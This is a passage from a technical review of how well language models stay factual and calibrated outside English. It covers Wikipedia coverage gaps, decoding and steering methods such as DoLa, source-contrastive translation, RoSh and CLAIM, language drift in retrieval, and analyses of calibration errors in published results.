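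The passage may also not exist. For a smaller set of people, native annotators checked facts against different sources, using the whole internet as the standard. Spanish and Arabic Wikipedia were better than English Wikipedia for locally famous people, but Bengali Wikipedia was worse for every group, including local figures. *Locating information gaps and narrative inconsistencies* (2024) reports large differences in factual coverage between editions, and biographical facts with negative connotations were more likely to be prominent in Russian Wikipedia.

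Shafayat and colleagues avoided the smaller Wikipedia editions by translating every biography into English and checking it against English Wikipedia. To test the translation step, they had GPT-4 translate English biographies that people had already marked into eight languages, then ran the translations through the whole process. The average error was at most 4 points in any language. The error may be larger for text a model writes unaided in Swahili or Bengali, which is probably harder to translate back than GPT-4's clean translations.

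With the other Wikipedias as the reference instead, the error grew steadily as the articles got shorter. It was lower for French, Spanish and German than for Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic. Combining the articles from several European languages brought it close to zero, but this doesn't help when the subject, such as a local politician, has only one short article in one language.

In a test that used English Wikipedia as the reference, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more accurate biographies of national leaders in English, Spanish, French, German and Swahili than in Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. Accuracy did not closely follow the amount of text available in each language, since Swahili has much less than Chinese. The English biographies also contained more correct facts in total, an advantage that the accuracy percentage doesn't show.

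### Datasets with marked spans

Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, both from 2025, test whether detectors can find the exact part of an answer that is unsupported, such as a wrong year in an otherwise correct sentence. Each covers 14 languages. In Mu-SHROOM, a competition for research teams, people marked the unsupported spans, and detectors are scored on how closely their marks overlap with those spans. PsiloQA automates the process. GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia passages, other models answered without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked the errors. This makes a large dataset affordable, but a detector trained on it may learn GPT-4o's mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels would count those mistakes as correct.

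## Do the gains from faithful decoding survive in other languages?

Researchers have tested few faithful decoding methods outside English, and the results depend heavily on the method. DoLa, which contrasts a model's layers, barely helped on mathematics problems in 11 languages, but it didn't help on those problems in English either. In translation, contrasting the true source with a random one removed most of the worst outputs, mainly in low-resource languages. A search of research preprints found no tests of context-aware decoding (CAD) outside English.

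### DoLa on school mathematics

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, ran DoLa on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages. These are English, six other high-resource languages and four low-resource ones (Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili). DoLa changed average accuracy across the 11 languages by +0.4 points for Mistral-7B, +0.2 each for Baichuan2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, −0.5 for LLaMA3-8B and −4.5 for DeepSeek-7B.

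Zhu and colleagues blame a language mismatch. DoLa takes its reference prediction from an early layer, and they argue that early layers predict English tokens even when the model is writing in another language. To support this, they applied the logit lens to Mistral-7B while it solved the Chinese problems. At positions where the final output was a Chinese character, the top-ranked token was almost never Chinese until the last few layers. This fits earlier work by Wendler and colleagues, in which models seemed to represent a concept first and convert it into the target language near the end. However, the count doesn't show that the early tokens were English, and the logit lens is unreliable on early layers in some models.

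A made-up example shows how a mismatch could do harm. Suppose the final layer gives the Chinese word for "eight" a probability of 0.5 and the word for "nine" 0.4. If the early layer puts nearly all its probability on English words, it might give the two Chinese words only 0.000004 and 0.000001. The log-ratios of final to early probability are then 11.7 for "eight" and 12.9 for "nine", so DoLa switches to "nine" because of a difference between two tiny probabilities that is probably noise.

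Their fix gets the reference prediction by skipping about an eighth of the layers, somewhere in the lower half of the model, and keeping the top layers. The prediction then comes out in the right language but is based on poorer processing of the problem. One version picks where the skip starts at random for each problem. The other finds the layer where the entropy of the provisional prediction drops sharply and skips the layers just below it.

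In a trial with Mistral-7B on five languages, accuracy depended on which layers were skipped. Skipping four layers a quarter of the way up gave an average accuracy of 39.0%, while skipping four near the top gave 33.9%, about the same as using no contrast (33.8%). On the full test, the random version raised average accuracy by 4.7 points for Mistral-7B, 4.2 for LLaMA3-8B and 1.5 to 2.0 for the other three models.

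### Does the language mismatch explain the failure?

If it did, DoLa should work only in English, and the repair should help mostly in other languages. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, separately for English and other languages. "Layer skipping" is the random version.

| Model | DoLa, English | DoLa, other ten | Layer skipping, English | Layer skipping, other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
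| Mistral-7B | +0.4 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | −6.0 | −4.3 | +3.6 | +1.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B | −2.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | −0.8 | −0.5 | +1.6 | +4.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | −2.0 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 |

DoLa lost an average of 2.2 points in English and 0.7 in the other languages. Layer skipping gained 2.3 points in English and 2.8 in the other languages. DoLa therefore had hardly any gain in English to carry over to other languages, and layer skipping fixed a problem that also existed in English.

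A further experiment on Mistral-7B supports the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues again removed the top layers from the reference prediction and kept the rest of their method. This lowered scores by 4.0 points in English and 5.0 in the other languages with the random version, and by 8.8 and 5.4 with the entropy version. (Their appendix prints an average of 26.7 for one of these runs, but its 11 scores average 24.3.) English text needs no conversion into another language, so the top layers must contribute something else. They may help by sharpening the reference prediction, since PruneCD improved on DoLa in English by letting the last layers sharpen one that was nearly uniform. A language mismatch may still add to the problem, for instance in LLaMA3-8B, where layer skipping helped more outside English.

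Scores for single languages are too noisy to settle the question. With 250 problems and an accuracy of 35%, the standard error is about 3 points. In Telugu, Mistral-7B's improvement from 2.0% to 6.8% means 17 correct answers instead of 5. The averages across languages are less noisy, but they are noisier than averages over 2,750 separate problems would be, because every language has translations of the same 250. DoLa's changes of half a point or less are indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek's loss is harder to attribute to chance, since accuracy fell in nine of the 11 languages. The same is true of Mistral's gain from layer skipping, which appeared in all 11.

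MGSM also measures reasoning rather than factuality. Each problem supplies every fact the model needs, so a wrong answer usually comes from a mistake in the working. The test therefore does not show whether layer skipping would reduce false statements about the world in Bengali or Swahili.

### Contrasting the source in translation

Translation offers a more direct test of faithfulness, because the output should contain only what the source contains. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, start from the idea that a sentence detached from its source should be about as likely under any other source. They pair the true source X with a randomly chosen sentence X′ and look for the translation with the highest score:

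score = Σᵢ log [ p(yᵢ | X, earlier tokens) − λ × p(yᵢ | X′, earlier tokens) ]

This method subtracts probabilities, whereas CAD subtracts logits. With λ at 0.7, the value used in the paper, a token in a stock phrase that has a probability of 0.5 under both sources gets a score of only 0.15. A token with a probability of 0.4 under the true source and 0.01 under the random one gets 0.393.

The same formula can also discourage output in the wrong language (off-target output). The program keeps the true source but changes the target-language marker to English and, separately, to the source language. It then subtracts the predictions made with each of these markers, using a weight of 0.1 for each.

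Sennrich and colleagues tested both contrasts on two dedicated translation models, M2M-100 (418 million parameters) and SMaLL-100, over 57 pairs of source and target language. They counted a translation as very poor if it scored below 10 on chrF2, which compares its characters with those of a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. This is only a rough sign of unsupported output, because text in the wrong language scores just as badly. The table gives the percentage of very poor translations by M2M-100:

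| Directions | Ordinary decoding | Source contrast | Both contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among Afrikaans, Asturian, Croatian, Pashto, Urdu and Zulu | 13.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Mixed pairs without English, such as German–Hungarian | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| English to and from French and German | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All 57 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

For SMaLL-100 the overall share fell from 5.6% to 1.8%. M2M-100's average quality, measured by chrF2, also improved in the first group, from 28.8 to 32.1, but dipped from 61.3 to 60.7 between English and French or German, where there were no very poor translations to remove. The experiments used the same weights for every direction, so a developer could avoid the dip by switching the contrast off for languages that the model already translates well.

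The source contrast made M2M-100 translate into English by mistake more often. Out of 57,684 translations, 260 were wrongly in English under ordinary decoding and 375 with the source contrast. Adding the language contrast cut the number to 88. For translation from Asturian into Zulu, the share of English output rose from 5.5% to 9.9% with the source contrast, then fell to 2.7% when the language contrast was added. One possible reason for the rise is that the model is also asked for Zulu when it is given the random source, so its prediction favours common Zulu words. Subtracting that prediction makes those words less likely and English words relatively more likely.

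Sennrich and colleagues ran a much smaller test on large language models. They asked Llama 2 Chat to translate from English into German and French, and subtracted a weighted version of the predictions it made when prompted for English output instead. Off-target output generally fell as the weight rose, and translation quality improved until the weight passed 0.7. They didn't try the source contrast on Llama 2, so the large reductions in very poor translations were shown only in small, specialised models.

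### Moving hidden states towards English

Some errors outside English may occur because a model fails to express knowledge it has. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, had eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters judge 1,500 claims as true or false in English and seven other languages. They scored each claim by the logit for "true" minus the logit for "false". The AUROC, which is the chance that a true claim scores higher than a false one, averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. Llama-3B's AUROC in Arabic was 0.523, close to chance, but a simple classifier trained on its hidden states reached 0.871.

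Their remedy, RoSh, is a form of activation steering that moves the hidden states for each language towards the English ones:

h ← (h − average for the language) × R + English average

R is a rotation that brings the hidden states for 750 claims in, say, Arabic as close as possible to those for the same claims in English. A rotation keeps all distances between points, so it can't discard information. The program applies the change at up to three layers, and only at the position where the model gives its verdict.

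On 750 new claims, the average score outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859, closing about three quarters of the gap with English. The original gap was probably a little wider than Ahmad and colleagues report, because DeepSeek-67B's scores for the separate languages average 0.830, not the printed 0.861. Llama-3B improved from 0.740 to 0.829 and Mistral-7B from 0.704 to 0.809. The five models with 24 billion parameters or more gained only 0.01 to 0.02, since their gaps were already small.

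The controls make the result more convincing. When Ahmad and colleagues matched each claim with the wrong English claim before fitting the rotation, the score dropped to 0.621. An unrestricted linear map, which can stretch and flatten as well as rotate, scored 0.786, below the 0.820 they report for the unmodified models in this comparison. They first tried a single steering vector per language but dropped it because it failed the mismatched-claims control on four of six models.

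RoSh still needs labels to choose the layers, and parallel claims in both languages. The seven languages were Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish, so the low-resource languages with the greatest need are missing. Giving a one-word verdict on a claim is also much simpler than writing an answer. But on KLAR, a multilingual set of facts, RoSh raised the accuracy of three 8-billion-parameter models by an average of 5.6 points, which suggests its benefit isn't limited to true-or-false questions.

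### Prompts compared with internal edits

Simpler methods may work as well. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, studied facts with more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of a person with dual citizenship. A model may favour one answer when the question is in English and the other when it is in Bulgarian. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian, either by telling it to take the perspective of a speaker of that language or by adding a steering vector to its hidden states.

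The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the answers to English prompts and the answers in the other language, where 0 means the same mix of answers. It covers one of three ways in which Manev paired English answers with the target language's answers:

| Target language | No intervention | Perspective prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 |
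| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 |

Across the three pairings, the prompt came closer to the target in five of nine cases and the vector in four, so they performed about equally well on the facts they were meant to shift. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, the prompt changed the answers very little, but one Bulgarian vector worsened the answers for 182 subjects and improved them for 36, and a Spanish one worsened 234 and improved 58. Finding the vectors also took a search over 48 layers and 15 strengths.

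None of this shows that the answers became more accurate. The measure is agreement with the same model's answers in another language, and if its Bulgarian answers are worse than its English ones, moving towards them does harm. Speakers of a language in which the model's answers are less accurate would usually want the opposite shift.

Two other studies used prompts in that more useful direction. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), adding the English name of a question's subject to a prompt in another language substantially improved both factual recall and agreement between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) prompted models for facts across languages, using benchmarks that covered 17 languages. This improved recall more per unit of computation than further work in the original language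 alone, and it improved consistency by more than the gain in accuracy could explain. Unlike steering and RoSh, these methods also work with closed models.

### Questions about images

Vision-language models show a wide gap between languages, and one of the few tests of a contrastive decoder outside English was run on them. In *CLAIM*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two of these models whether a given object appears in a photograph. The object was present in half the questions, so guessing would score 50%.

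CLAIM is another steering method. It finds the attention heads whose response to an image differs most between an English question and its translation. Using 1,000 images, it estimates the average difference for each head, then adds that difference to the head's output whenever the question is not in English. The table gives accuracy averaged over nine test settings and five languages other than English, and includes visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the noisy-image method.

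| Model | English, ordinary | Others, ordinary | Others, VCD | Others, CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.9 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 85.7 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 79.4 |

VCD had little effect on average, but its effect varied widely between languages. For Qwen-VL-Chat, it raised accuracy by 3.5 points in Spanish and 1.8 in German, and lowered it by 0.4 in Chinese, 1.5 in Russian and 7.7 in Hindi. A developer who tested it only in Spanish would have seen a gain and missed the large loss in Hindi. Ye and colleagues give no English scores for VCD, so their table doesn't show whether a gain in English was lost in the other languages.

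CLAIM's gains are much larger, but some of them may come from correcting a bias toward answering "no". LLaVA's baseline accuracy in Spanish stayed between 62.4% and 64.0% in all nine settings, even though the settings vary in difficulty and its English accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 91.0%. A model that answers "no" to most questions would produce this pattern, because it would be right about nearly every absent object, however plausible, and wrong about most of the objects that are present. Ye and colleagues also found that differences estimated from Chinese questions worked almost as well for LLaVA in the other languages, which suggests that much of the correction isn't specific to any one language.

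### When the passage is in another language

CAD is naturally suited to systems that retrieve passages and answer from them. For speakers of low-resource languages, the right passage is often in another language. In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) searched Wikipedia in many languages for answers to questions from MKQA, an open-ended question set. For 88% of the Khmer questions they used, only passages in other languages contained the answer.

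They then gave four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters a passage containing the right answer, either in the language of the question or in another language. Across 24 question languages, Aya-Expanse-8B correctly answered an average of 41.4% of the MKQA questions without a passage, 73.6% with a passage in the same language and 71.1% with one in a different language. A right answer counted in any language. On multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to name a letter, it scored 55.0% with either kind of passage.

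The models therefore understood foreign passages about as well as native ones, but they often answered in the wrong language, even though the prompt named the right one. Irrelevant passages hurt performance far more than foreign ones. When Qi and colleagues added three irrelevant passages to a useful foreign one, Aya's MKQA score fell from 71.1% to about 47%, whatever language the added passages were in.

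Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looked more closely at the wrong-language answers. They gave LLaMA3-8B questions, instructions and worked examples in Chinese, and changed only the language of the passages. The model answered in Chinese 92.0% of the time with Chinese passages and 68.4% of the time with English ones. Russian and Arabic passages also made Chinese answers less frequent, but most of the wrong-language answers were in English, not in the language of the passage. When the model answered in the wrong language, it had often started reasoning in the right one and switched partway through.

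After the first few tokens, their remedy multiplies the logits of target-language tokens by 1.1 and those of other languages' tokens by 0.9, leaving digits and punctuation unchanged. For Chinese questions with English passages, this raised the share of answers in Chinese from 68.4% to 90.6% and ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference answers, from 0.182 to 0.306. Translating the non-Chinese answers into Chinese instead gave a ROUGE of 0.263, so most of the gain in overlap came from having the answer in the right language. Banning other languages' tokens altogether lowered ROUGE to 0.155 and cut the reasoning short.

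The multiplication works as intended only when the logits are positive. If a target-language token and another token both have logits of 10, they become 11 and 9, which favours the target-language token. But if both have logits of −2, they become −2.2 and −1.8, which favours the other token. Adding a fixed bonus to the logits of target-language tokens would avoid this.

A passage's language may also affect how readily a model follows it. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) created knowledge conflicts in ten languages for six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. On questions about names and other simple facts, the models kept only 13.4% of their correct answers when a passage in the same language contradicted them, ranging from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese. When a model was wrong and the passage was right, the model corrected its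 answer 81.0% of the time. With ordinary decoding, the models thus already follow most passages in all ten languages, which limits what CAD could add on questions like these.

Evidence in Chinese, Japanese or Bengali was less persuasive on these factual questions than on questions that required reasoning, while evidence in Icelandic or Swahili was about equally persuasive on both. Zhao and colleagues conclude that similarity between languages matters more for facts than the amount of training text does. The writing system may also explain the difference, because an Icelandic passage often spells a name as an English one does, while a Chinese passage gives it in characters that the model must convert.

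### What CAD might do outside English

The original tests by Shi and colleagues and the later ones by Jiang and colleagues used English data. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) compares CAD with AdaCAD, CoCoA and a more cautious decoder, but its printed examples are also in English. *Towards Typologically Aware Rescoring to Mitigate Unfaithfulness in Lower-Resource Languages* (2025) is the nearest attempt at a non-contrastive faithfulness method for lower-resource languages. In its test, which used 80 prompts based on 20 news paragraphs, models had to choose the more faithful of two prepared summaries, but a model that can do this may still write unfaithful summaries itself.

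What follows is therefore inference from CAD's formula and from the studies of off-target output. CAD amplifies every change that the passage makes to the token scores, and a passage in English changes the language of the likely answer as well as its content. Suppose a user asks in Russian for the capital of Russia and the system retrieves an English article. Some invented logits for the first token of the answer:

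| | "Москва" | "Moscow" |
|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Without the passage | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Ordinary decoding gives the city's name in Russian, but CAD gives it in English, because the passage raised the score of the English spelling far more than that of the Russian one. Any α above about 0.53 would have this effect. An Arabic or Russian passage could also push the answer into English, given the drift that Li and colleagues observed. Source-contrastive translation also increased English output, which shows that a contrast meant to improve content can change the output language, although the mechanism there may be different.

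AdaCAD might not prevent this, because a switch from Russian to English makes the predictions with and without the passage very different even when both name the same city. The decoder would then treat the change of language as a knowledge conflict and strengthen the contrast.

It might help to replace the English passage in the reference prompt with an unrelated English passage rather than remove it, much as factorized contrastive decoding (FCD) does in English. Both prompts would then make English output more likely, and the subtraction would cancel part of that effect while keeping the effect of the relevant content. The program could also add a language contrast like the one used in translation. In either case, a test would need to score an answer's content separately from its language.

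## Are models as well calibrated in other languages as in English?

In most tests, models are less well calibrated in other languages than in English. The size of the gap depends on the model, the source of the confidence score and how researchers average the errors. Some of the largest published figures appear to contain a calculation error.

The first evidence came from older multilingual models. According to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), Ahuja and colleagues found in 2022 that these models were less well calibrated in low-resource languages and in languages that differ a lot from English. Yang and colleagues then found a similar gap in question-answering models, and closed part of it by using calibration examples in several languages.

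Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, turned to chat models. They had GPT-4 translate four English question sets (trivia, school mathematics, common sense and science) into French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. They took confidence from token probabilities, from P(True) and from a number that the model states. The table averages the results over the four sets and the three kinds of confidence, with ECE as a percentage:

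| | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 23.0 | 29.8 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECE | 22.8 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Both models were worst calibrated in Thai, but Llama was as well calibrated in French as in English. AUROC differed little, so the models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all five languages. Most of the calibration gap came from the scale of the scores, which a developer can correct afterwards. The test may understate the problem, because Xue and colleagues dropped questions whose translations did not match in meaning. That removed 762 of the 2,000 trivia questions and left the ones that translate easily.

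English also lost some of its advantage on local subjects. Xue and colleagues built a set of 857 questions about the culture, history and geography of places where each of the five languages is spoken. Llama was generally more accurate, and its token probabilities more reliable, when a question was asked in the language of the place it was about. They then had the model identify the language most closely related to each question and answer in that language. Its accuracy was 79.5% and its ECE 10.3%, compared with 77.7% and 12.2% for English, the best single language.

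### Eight model families

The largest study by number of languages is by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*. They tested models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of four-option questions that people had translated. MMMLU covers school and professional subjects in 15 languages, and Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language versions. Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the option letter it picks. These are the MMMLU results:

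| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other 14 | AUROC, English | AUROC, other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 4.6 | 23.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.1 | 26.2 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 34.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 20.7 | 26.8 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 | 21.2 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.1 | 13.7 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
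| Olmo-3-7B | 28.7 | 27.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Seven of the eight models had a lower ECE in English. The exception, Olmo3, was poorly calibrated in every language. When Zhou and colleagues resampled the questions to estimate the uncertainty, the ECE gap was clear for five models and the AUROC gap for seven. Unlike the models in Xue and colleagues' test, these models were noticeably worse at ranking their answers outside English, and rescaling the scores would not correct that.

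Qwen3's gap was 1.6 points and Qwen2.5's was 5.5. Zhou and colleagues point out that Qwen3 was trained on text in 119 languages and Qwen2.5 on text in 29. Wider coverage may well have narrowed the gap, but Qwen3 also had twice as much training text overall.

The models erred in different directions. LLaMA3 was nearly calibrated in English, with an average confidence of 58.8% and an accuracy of 61.2%. In other languages it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 34.5% and an accuracy of 41.2%. Outside English, 79% of its correct answers had a confidence below 50%, compared with 26% in English. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

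### A probable error in the MMMLU figures

LLaMA3's results in Chinese are inconsistent. The main table gives an ECE of 41.9%, a Brier score of 19.6%, an accuracy of 23.1% and an AUROC of 0.51. An appendix gives an average confidence of 22.2% for correct answers and 23.6% for wrong ones.

Under the usual definition, ECE cannot exceed the average distance between each answer's confidence and its outcome, because grouping answers into bins can only cancel errors. Here that distance is:

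0.231 × (1 − 0.222) + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.36

An ECE of 41.9% is therefore impossible. The Brier score, accuracy and AUROC are consistent with the appendix, so the ECE is the figure that doesn't fit. Zhou and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the Brier score and ECE to a collapse in accuracy. They argue that the Brier score rewards low confidence in answers that are mostly wrong, while ECE measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy within bins. But if confidence clusters around 23% and accuracy is also 23%, the two hardly differ, and ECE should be low as well.

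Other rows have the same problem. The square of the ECE can never exceed the Brier score, but it does in 10 of the 60 rows that the appendix gives for Mistral, Qwen2.5, Phi and DeepSeek. Aya's printed ECE on MMMLU, 24.4%, is instead too low. ECE must be at least as large as the difference between average confidence (76.9%) and accuracy (48.8%), which is 28 points.

A likely cause is that the program gave every bin the same weight, however few answers it contained. Mistral's row for Bengali suggests this, because only 0.1% of its answers were right, so the gap in each bin is almost equal to the bin's average confidence. The midpoints of ten equal bins average 50%, close to the printed ECE of 49.7%. Given the Brier score of 11.7%, the properly weighted figure is at most about 34%. Equal weighting is an inference from the printed numbers, but it explains both the figures that are too high and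 the one that is too low.

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model that gets one answer in 1,000 right is probably not choosing among the four letters at all. LLaMA3 can read Chinese, since it correctly answered 77% and 81% of the questions in Belebele's two Chinese versions. Its average confidence on MMMLU was also below 25% in Chinese and Japanese, which couldn't happen if the probabilities of the four letters added up to one, as the paper's definition requires. The program probably used probabilities over the whole vocabulary. If so, some of LLaMA3's underconfidence may be probability that went to other tokens, such as characters in the local script, rather than doubt about the answer.

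These failures affect the averages. Leaving out the seven languages in which Mistral scored below 25% reduces its ECE gap from 10 points to 2. LLaMA3's gap hardly changes without Chinese, but it is much smaller under other measures:

| Measure for LLaMA3 | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| MMMLU, printed ECE | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| MMMLU, difference between average confidence and accuracy | 2.5 | 7.0 |
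| MMMLU, ECE from the probability of the full option text | 20.1 | 27.0 |
| MMMLU, ECE when the model writes its answer | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Belebele, ECE (average of all 122 versions) | 4.0 | 10.9 |

The second row is a lower limit for ECE, and the next two come from a smaller sample of questions. The Belebele figures pass the check against the Brier score. Together these rows suggest a gap of about 5 to 7 points for this model, rather than 18.5. The difference in ranking is better supported because AUROC, which measures it, doesn't use bins. When the model wrote its answer, AUROC was 0.76 in English and 0.50 in other languages, so outside English its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

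### Low ECE without useful confidence

Judged by reported ECE, LLaMA3 was better calibrated in Yoruba (8.2%) than in any other language except English. But it answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely better than guessing, with an average confidence of 29.4%. Its confidence was appropriately low, but with an AUROC of 0.58, it did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Portuguese had a higher ECE, at 10.5%, but an accuracy of 50.4% and an AUROC of 0.71, so a system that withheld low-confidence answers would be far more useful in Portuguese.

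The same thing happens on Belebele, where the ECE seems sound. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 2.1% in Lao and 2.5% in Ganda, both lower than in English, but its accuracy was 33% and 36% in those languages, compared with 88% in English. Ranking languages by ECE alone would put some of those with the lowest accuracy at the top.

The Brier score, where lower is better, can mislead in a similar way. LLaMA3 scored 19.4% in Yoruba and 21.9% in Spanish. Using the model's average accuracy in each language as the confidence for every answer would have scored 19.9% in Yoruba and 25.0% in Spanish. The model's own confidence therefore improved on that baseline by only 0.5 points in Yoruba, compared with 3.1 in Spanish, even though its Yoruba score was better.

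Pooling languages can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a test has equally many questions in two languages and the model's confidence is always 0.7. It gets 90% right in the first language and 50% in the second. Its accuracy over the whole test is 0.7, the same as its confidence, so the pooled ECE is 0. For someone who uses only one of the languages, though, the ECE is 0.2, because the model is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second.

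Errors can cancel between tasks too. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option, for example to decide whether a request is harmful. When all the answers in each language were pooled, the ECE was 5.2% in English and averaged 4.1% across 13 other languages, so English looked worse. When the ECE was calculated separately for 17 kinds of task and then averaged, it was 7.2% in English, 9.5% in Swahili and Tamil, and 9.8% in Thai.

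### Confidence falls less than accuracy

The models that Du and colleagues tested are much newer than Zhou and colleagues' and have 26 to 57 billion parameters. Most of them build on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8. To compare languages fairly, Du and colleagues used matching questions in English and each other language. The table gives the average change from English, in percentage points:

| Language | Accuracy | Confidence |
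|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 |

On average, confidence fell half as much as accuracy, so the models became more overconfident. Overconfidence rose in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. Ranking got slightly worse, with AUROC falling from 0.889 to 0.867.

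The averages combine models with very different results. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy, and the 13 built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. Overconfidence grew by 5.3 points in the first group and 1.5 in the second. Qwen3.8 already had this weakness in Tamil before developers fine-tuned it.

The type of translation also matters. Du and colleagues tested models on the same questions translated by people and by a language model. With the language model's translations, accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.7% on Belebele and from 81.2% to 87.1% on XNLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Overconfidence also fell. Machine translations may be easier for these models because they stay closer to the English original. A study that relies on them, as Xue and colleagues' did, can therefore make the gap between English and other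 languages look smaller than it would be for text that people write.

### Generated answers

Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap when LLaMA3 wrote its own answers. They used MKQA for factual questions in seven languages and MGSM for mathematics problems in eight. The table gives the ECE:

| Source of confidence | MKQA, English | MKQA, others | MGSM, English | MGSM, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
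| Average token probability | 13.5 | 33.9 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| Top-two margin | 10.6 | 34.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| P(True) | 19.2 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Stated number | 26.9 | 41.1 | 12.8 | 23.8 |

English had the lower calibration error (ECE) in every comparison, although the paper prints the difference for P(True) on MGSM with the wrong sign. Accuracy was also higher in English. On MKQA it was 52.0%, compared with an average of 33.0% in the other languages, and on MGSM it was 65.6%, compared with 42.1%.

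Per-language results show why the token-based scores did so badly. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For average token probability on MGSM, that sum is between 84% and 87% in all eight languages, although accuracy ranges from 65.6% in English to 14.0% in Bengali. On MKQA, the sum is between 64% and 69%. The score hardly changes with the language, so ECE rises by almost exactly as much as accuracy falls.

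On MGSM, P(True) had an ECE between 9.5% and 17.1% in every language, including Bengali, where the token probabilities had a very large error. An ECE of 12.2% with an accuracy of 14.0% means that the average P(True) in Bengali was at most about 26%, compared with at least 55% in English, so P(True) fell as accuracy fell. Zhou and colleagues discount this result because the prompt asking the model to check its answer was in English, which they think made the model ignore the language of the question. But a score that didn't depend on the language would also have had a very large error in Bengali. P(True) did worse on MKQA, so it is not a general solution.

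Some of the gap on MKQA may come from grading by string matching, which can reject a correct answer that spells a name differently in Thai or Japanese. MGSM answers are numbers, so they are less prone to this problem, but the gap there was at least as large for the token-based scores.

### Instruction tuning

Training a model to follow instructions may add to the overconfidence. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three small base models and tested them on GlobalMMLU, a benchmark with the same school and professional questions in 42 languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 43.1% to about 44%, while ECE rose from 2.3% to just over 7%. In Yoruba, which was absent from the fine-tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not, so a model can become more overconfident even in a language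 it was not fine-tuned on.

These ECE figures are also far below the 23.1% that Zhou and colleagues report for the official instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The training and scoring differed, but the gap is another reason to doubt the 23.1% figure.

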